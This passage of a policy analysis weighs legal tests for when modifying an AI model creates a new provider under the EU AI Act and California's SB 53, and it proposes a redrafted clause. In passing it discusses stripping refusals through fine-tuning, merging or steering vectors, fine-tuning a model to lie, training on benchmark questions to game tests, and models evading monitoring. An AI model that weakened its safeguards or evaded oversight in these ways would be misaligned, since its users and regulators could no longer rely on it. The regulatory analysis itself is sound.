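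Other rules may still apply to the modifier, including those for high-risk products. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model also becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They want manufacturer status to match provider status under the AI Act. A company that changes a model only slightly could then escape both statuses, unless regulators and courts also adopt their check for increased risk.

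### Small changes under California's law

Under either reading of SB 53, the effects of a small fine-tune on a frontier model do not determine whether the company that made it is covered. The narrower reading excludes the company however dangerous its version becomes, while the cumulative reading includes it even if the fine-tune only makes the model write shorter emails.

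## Choosing a better test than training compute

Neither the one-third rule nor California's compute threshold distinguishes a harmless fine-tune from a dangerous one. Researchers and companies have proposed several other tests. A legal test that replaces compute should work before release, be affordable for a small firm, resist manipulation, and detect changes in a model's alignment as well as its capabilities. Compute does well on the first two requirements, since anyone with the training records can calculate it quickly, but it does not measure alignment.

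### Comparing capability profiles

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed, not how much work went into changing it. They start from the method Burden and colleagues developed for identifying general-purpose models, which gives a model a level for each of four broad abilities. These four levels are the model's capability profile. The distance between the original profile and the altered one is the sum of the absolute differences:

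d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

Here o is the original model's level and a is the altered model's. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes the example model on medical records, and both versions take the test.

| Ability | Example model | Hospital's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
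| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Distance | | | 0.8 |

The gain in comprehension adds to the distance instead of cancelling the losses. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference, here 0.4, but that would ignore the other three abilities. They prefer the sum because the distances from successive modifications add up, as long as no later change reverses an earlier one. If another company moved the same levels a further 0.5 in total in the same directions, its version would be 1.3 from the example model. A regulator could therefore catch a chain of modest modifications by comparing the last version with the first.

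The researchers don't say how large the distance must be before the altered model counts as new. They call this mostly a policy choice that may require data on how many altered models each threshold would count as new. The threshold must at least exceed the random variation in a single model's scores.

The four broad levels are also coarse, so a version that improved only at designing pathogens would hardly change any of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this because they think a general-purpose model should count as new only when its behaviour changes across many tasks.

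### Comparing individual answers

Their alternative compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It uses chance-adjusted probability agreement (CAPA), a measure that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, an evaluator multiplies the probabilities the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

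expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options per question. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose the example model and a modified version each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with complete confidence. They give the same answer to 74 questions, 70 of them correctly and four with the same mistake. The observed agreement is 0.74, and the expected agreement is

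0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653.

The score is (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.25. The models are equally accurate but agree only a little more often than they would by chance. If their mistakes fell at the same levels of difficulty, their capability profiles would be identical and the distance between the profiles would be zero.

The formula can give a misleading result for a model that is unsure of its answers. For example, a model might give 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three on every question. When an evaluator compares this model with itself, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so it scores 0 even though nothing has changed. A regulator would have to use the original's score against itself as the baseline, or treat each model's chosen answer as certain. Goel and colleagues found that the second, simpler method predicts less about how models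 behave in use.

CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. With questions about pathogens, it could detect the narrow improvement that a capability profile misses, but covering every subject would take an impractical number of benchmarks, which is the main reason Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles. CAPA also works best on multiple-choice questions, and when they wrote, nobody had tested its extension to other formats.

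### Cost, manipulation and alignment

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct testing to be "moderately burdensome". Answering 16,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each takes the example model 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs about $2 at the price used in the earlier examples. Most of the expense is paying staff who can run the tests properly.

A public authority could reduce that expense by doing the experiments itself. In the protocol the researchers outline, it would apply one technique, such as quantisation, at several strengths to several models and measure how far each model's profile moves. If the number of bits predicted that distance well, a firm could look up the expected change and skip the test.

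This shortcut wouldn't work for alignment, because the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the data contains, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

Direct measurement also misses changes in how a model tends to behave if it covers only capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities but leave this for future work. Under the current proposal, someone could fine-tune the example model until it lied to users, and if its four capability levels hadn't changed, the distance would still be zero and the two versions would legally count as the same model.

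A modifier could also avoid becoming a provider by training its version on the benchmark questions until its scores matched the original's. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but then a small firm couldn't run the test on its own. The classified federal benchmark has the same drawback.

### Testing the base and modified models together

Hacker and Holweg propose that the companies involved run the same tests on the original and modified models and compare the results. One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic origin. If the original model treats 12 pairs unequally and the modified one 90, the fine-tuning data is the likely cause and the modifier is responsible. If both treat 90 unequally, the problem comes from the original.

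The original provider would test its model under general conditions, and each modifier would test its own version for its intended use. To make the comparison possible, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models and a voluntary register where modifiers describe their versions. A new law could presume that a model missing from the repository was defective. Its provider could rebut this presumption with documentation or by showing evidence in confidence to a neutral third party.

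Uploading the example model's 200 gigabytes would be easy, but a central repository of valuable weights would attract thieves. The repository would also be most useful for closed models, whose providers have the most to lose by depositing their weights. Providers could offer much of the benefit by keeping old versions available for testing through an interface.

Hacker and Holweg would add a check for new risks, called consequence scanning, to the one-third rule. The company modifying the model would list who the change could harm and how. The method comes from an engineering practice that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how easy to notice they are. The company would have to evaluate the risks of a substantial modification before release, while a minor one would require only an internal analysis and documentation, and small firms could use templates.

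A small firm could afford this, but a scan without tests finds only the risks its author thinks of. It would flag a dataset of hate speech, but probably not health advice that is subtly wrong. The firm also judges its own work and has an incentive to report no risks.

Hacker and Holweg are unusual in treating a change in alignment as a reason for new duties. Their summary classifies reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial modification, partly because it "alters value alignment". This classification is too broad, since a clinic that used a small training run to make its model more honest would become a provider. It also conflicts with their own principle that a modification is substantial when it substantially increases a risk.

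### Regulating the developer

A law could also apply to companies above a certain size and cover everything they train. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach to frontier AI in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. SB 53 partly follows this approach, because its heaviest duties depend on revenue as well as compute. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

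A company knows its size before it trains anything, so a test based on company size would exempt small firms without requiring them to test models or calculate compute. A large developer couldn't avoid the law by training more efficiently, so the law would cover leading models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 were. It would also cover the developer's small fine-tunes.

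Revenue is a poor measure of size for this purpose because a revenue threshold would exempt a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing, while covering a large hospital group that fine-tunes one model. Annual spending on AI development would be a better measure, though companies could dispute what counts as AI development. They could also move the work to a separate firm, so the law would have to combine the spending of affiliates, as SB 53 does for revenue.

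This approach works for duties aimed at the largest developers, but it doesn't help with modifiers, because it would never cover a person who spends $130 removing the refusals from published weights.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is a model's average loss per token on text it hasn't seen, and perplexity is e raised to that power. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

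*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to pass each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

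OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure in a post on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Companies can't yet compare their figures directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, or log-perplexity. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 980 on a document, but one divides it into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,960. Their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50, although they predict the text equally well. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The developers would also need a common test text,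 because OpenAI took its figures from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain note.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports them in detail.

Pre-training loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A rule setting a minimum loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

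Kaplan also thinks a developer could, with almost no effort, make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model built without the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, and so seem weaker than it was.

A limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and grading rules a model trains on) and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

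In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would not affect. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this held for closed models too, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

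Perplexity still has some use despite these objections. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would do some good as one part of a wider scheme. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is relevant to alignment, though a model may have it and never use it.

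But perplexity couldn't replace the one-third rule. The proposal measures perplexity before post-training, so fine-tuning the finished model wouldn't change the figure.

| Test | Works before release | Affordable for a small firm | Resists manipulation | Detects a change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Capability profiles | Yes | Probably, with shared tools | Partly | No |
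| Agreement between answers | Yes | Yes, if the question set is small | Partly | Only if the questions cover it |
| Joint testing and consequence scanning | Yes | Yes, in the simplified form | Only if someone checks the results | Yes, if the tests cover it |
| Size of the developer | Yes | Small firms are exempt | Mostly | No |
| Perplexity | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The best test for modifications is to compare the original and modified models, including their propensities, using questions the authority supplies. Compute can remain a simple trigger for very large changes.

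### How a definition gets changed

In the EU, the procedure for changing a rule depends on which text contains it. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and to add benchmarks for identifying models with systemic risk, so a capability test for this most regulated class could become law this way. Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three.

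A delegated act can't change the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), and the AI Act as adopted doesn't empower the Commission to decide by delegated act when a modifier becomes a provider. Hacker and Holweg recommend such a delegated act and suggest adding the necessary power when the legislature next amends the Act. The last amendments took about eight months, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to July 2026.

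The one-third rule is easier to change because it appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise itself. It went from the consultation draft to the final text in three months in 2025. But revised guidelines would still not bind the courts.

California's Department of Technology doesn't have to review the definition of "foundation model", or the undefined phrase "substantially modified", for its annual recommendations to the Legislature. New California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would probably apply from 2028 at the earliest.

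National standards bodies vote on draft amendments to ISO/IEC standards. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Voting on the generative AI amendment has closed, so anyone who wants a different definition of alignment may have to wait for a later amendment or the standard's regular review, which happens at least every five years.

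The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 in 2023 and would have to adopt the amendment separately. Even then, following the standard would create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose. Hacker and Holweg warn that the European AI standards are late, often too vague, and drafted by committees in which large technology companies have too much influence.

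### A redrafted clause on modification

The following clause could replace the one-third rule. It is written as an amendment to the AI Act because guidelines can't create a duty to test. The percentages are illustrative.

Under a proposed article, a person who changes another provider's general-purpose AI model and places the result on the market would become the provider of the changed model if the change is significant. The article would cover any change to the model's weights, and any stored values or code that alter its internal calculations, but not prompts, retrieved documents or external filters. A change would be significant if (a) its purpose is to weaken a safeguard or add a dangerous capability listed by the AI Office; (b) in the AI Office's test, the changed model scores at least five percentage points higher than the original on a listed capability, or gives harmful or deceptive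 answers at least two percentage points more often; or (c) it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The person would have to run the test before release, include prompts that resemble the training data, and keep the results. "The original" would mean the latest earlier version that has a provider under the Act.

Paragraph 2 covers adapters, merging and steering, so a company can't avoid the rule by making a change in software instead of in the weights file. Paragraph 4 requires testing with prompts that resemble the training data because some fine-tuned models misbehave mainly when given such prompts. Paragraph 5 adds together small changes made by successive companies. The compute rule remains because very large modifications usually involve new data that matters for copyright.

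| Change to the example model | One-third rule alone | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of accurate medical records | No new provider | No new provider, if the model passes the test |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 harmful examples, after which harmful answers rise from 1% to 6% | No new provider | New provider, because of the test |
| Merging with a copy that no longer refuses, to remove refusals | No new provider | New provider, because of the purpose |
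| Shipping the model with a steering vector that suppresses refusals | No new provider | New provider, because of the purpose |
| Training on another 6 trillion tokens of web text | New provider | New provider, because of the compute |
| Writing a new system prompt | No new provider | No new provider |

The main burden is the testing. Putting 1,000 questions to both versions of the example model would cost less than a dollar in computation, but someone has to set up the test and check the answers. If the clause covered 1% of the public repositories on Hugging Face, as in the earlier estimate, and each took two days to test, the total would be about 60,000 working days. The clause could exempt copies that have only been quantised, which would save much of this work but miss any whose safeguards were weakened by quantisation.

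Some harmless changes would fail the test by chance. If a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, random variation in a test of 1,000 questions would push about one unchanged model in 50 over the two-point limit. A second test would clear most of these false failures. The AI Office would also have to specify which judge model to use, since the choice can change the measured rate severalfold, and replace the questions regularly so that modifiers couldn't train on them.

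The purpose test would affect some people with good intentions. A researcher who publishes a model without refusals so that others can study safeguards would become a provider, unless the release was outside any commercial activity. The last company in a chain could also become responsible for changes that earlier companies made. It would need their records or a copy of the original model to run the comparison.

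A modifier who became a provider would still face mostly paperwork unless the model had systemic risk. To reduce the harm from a misaligned model without systemic risk, the legislature would also have to require the modifier to fix the problem or warn users. Even then, the clause would do little about someone who uploads altered weights anonymously.
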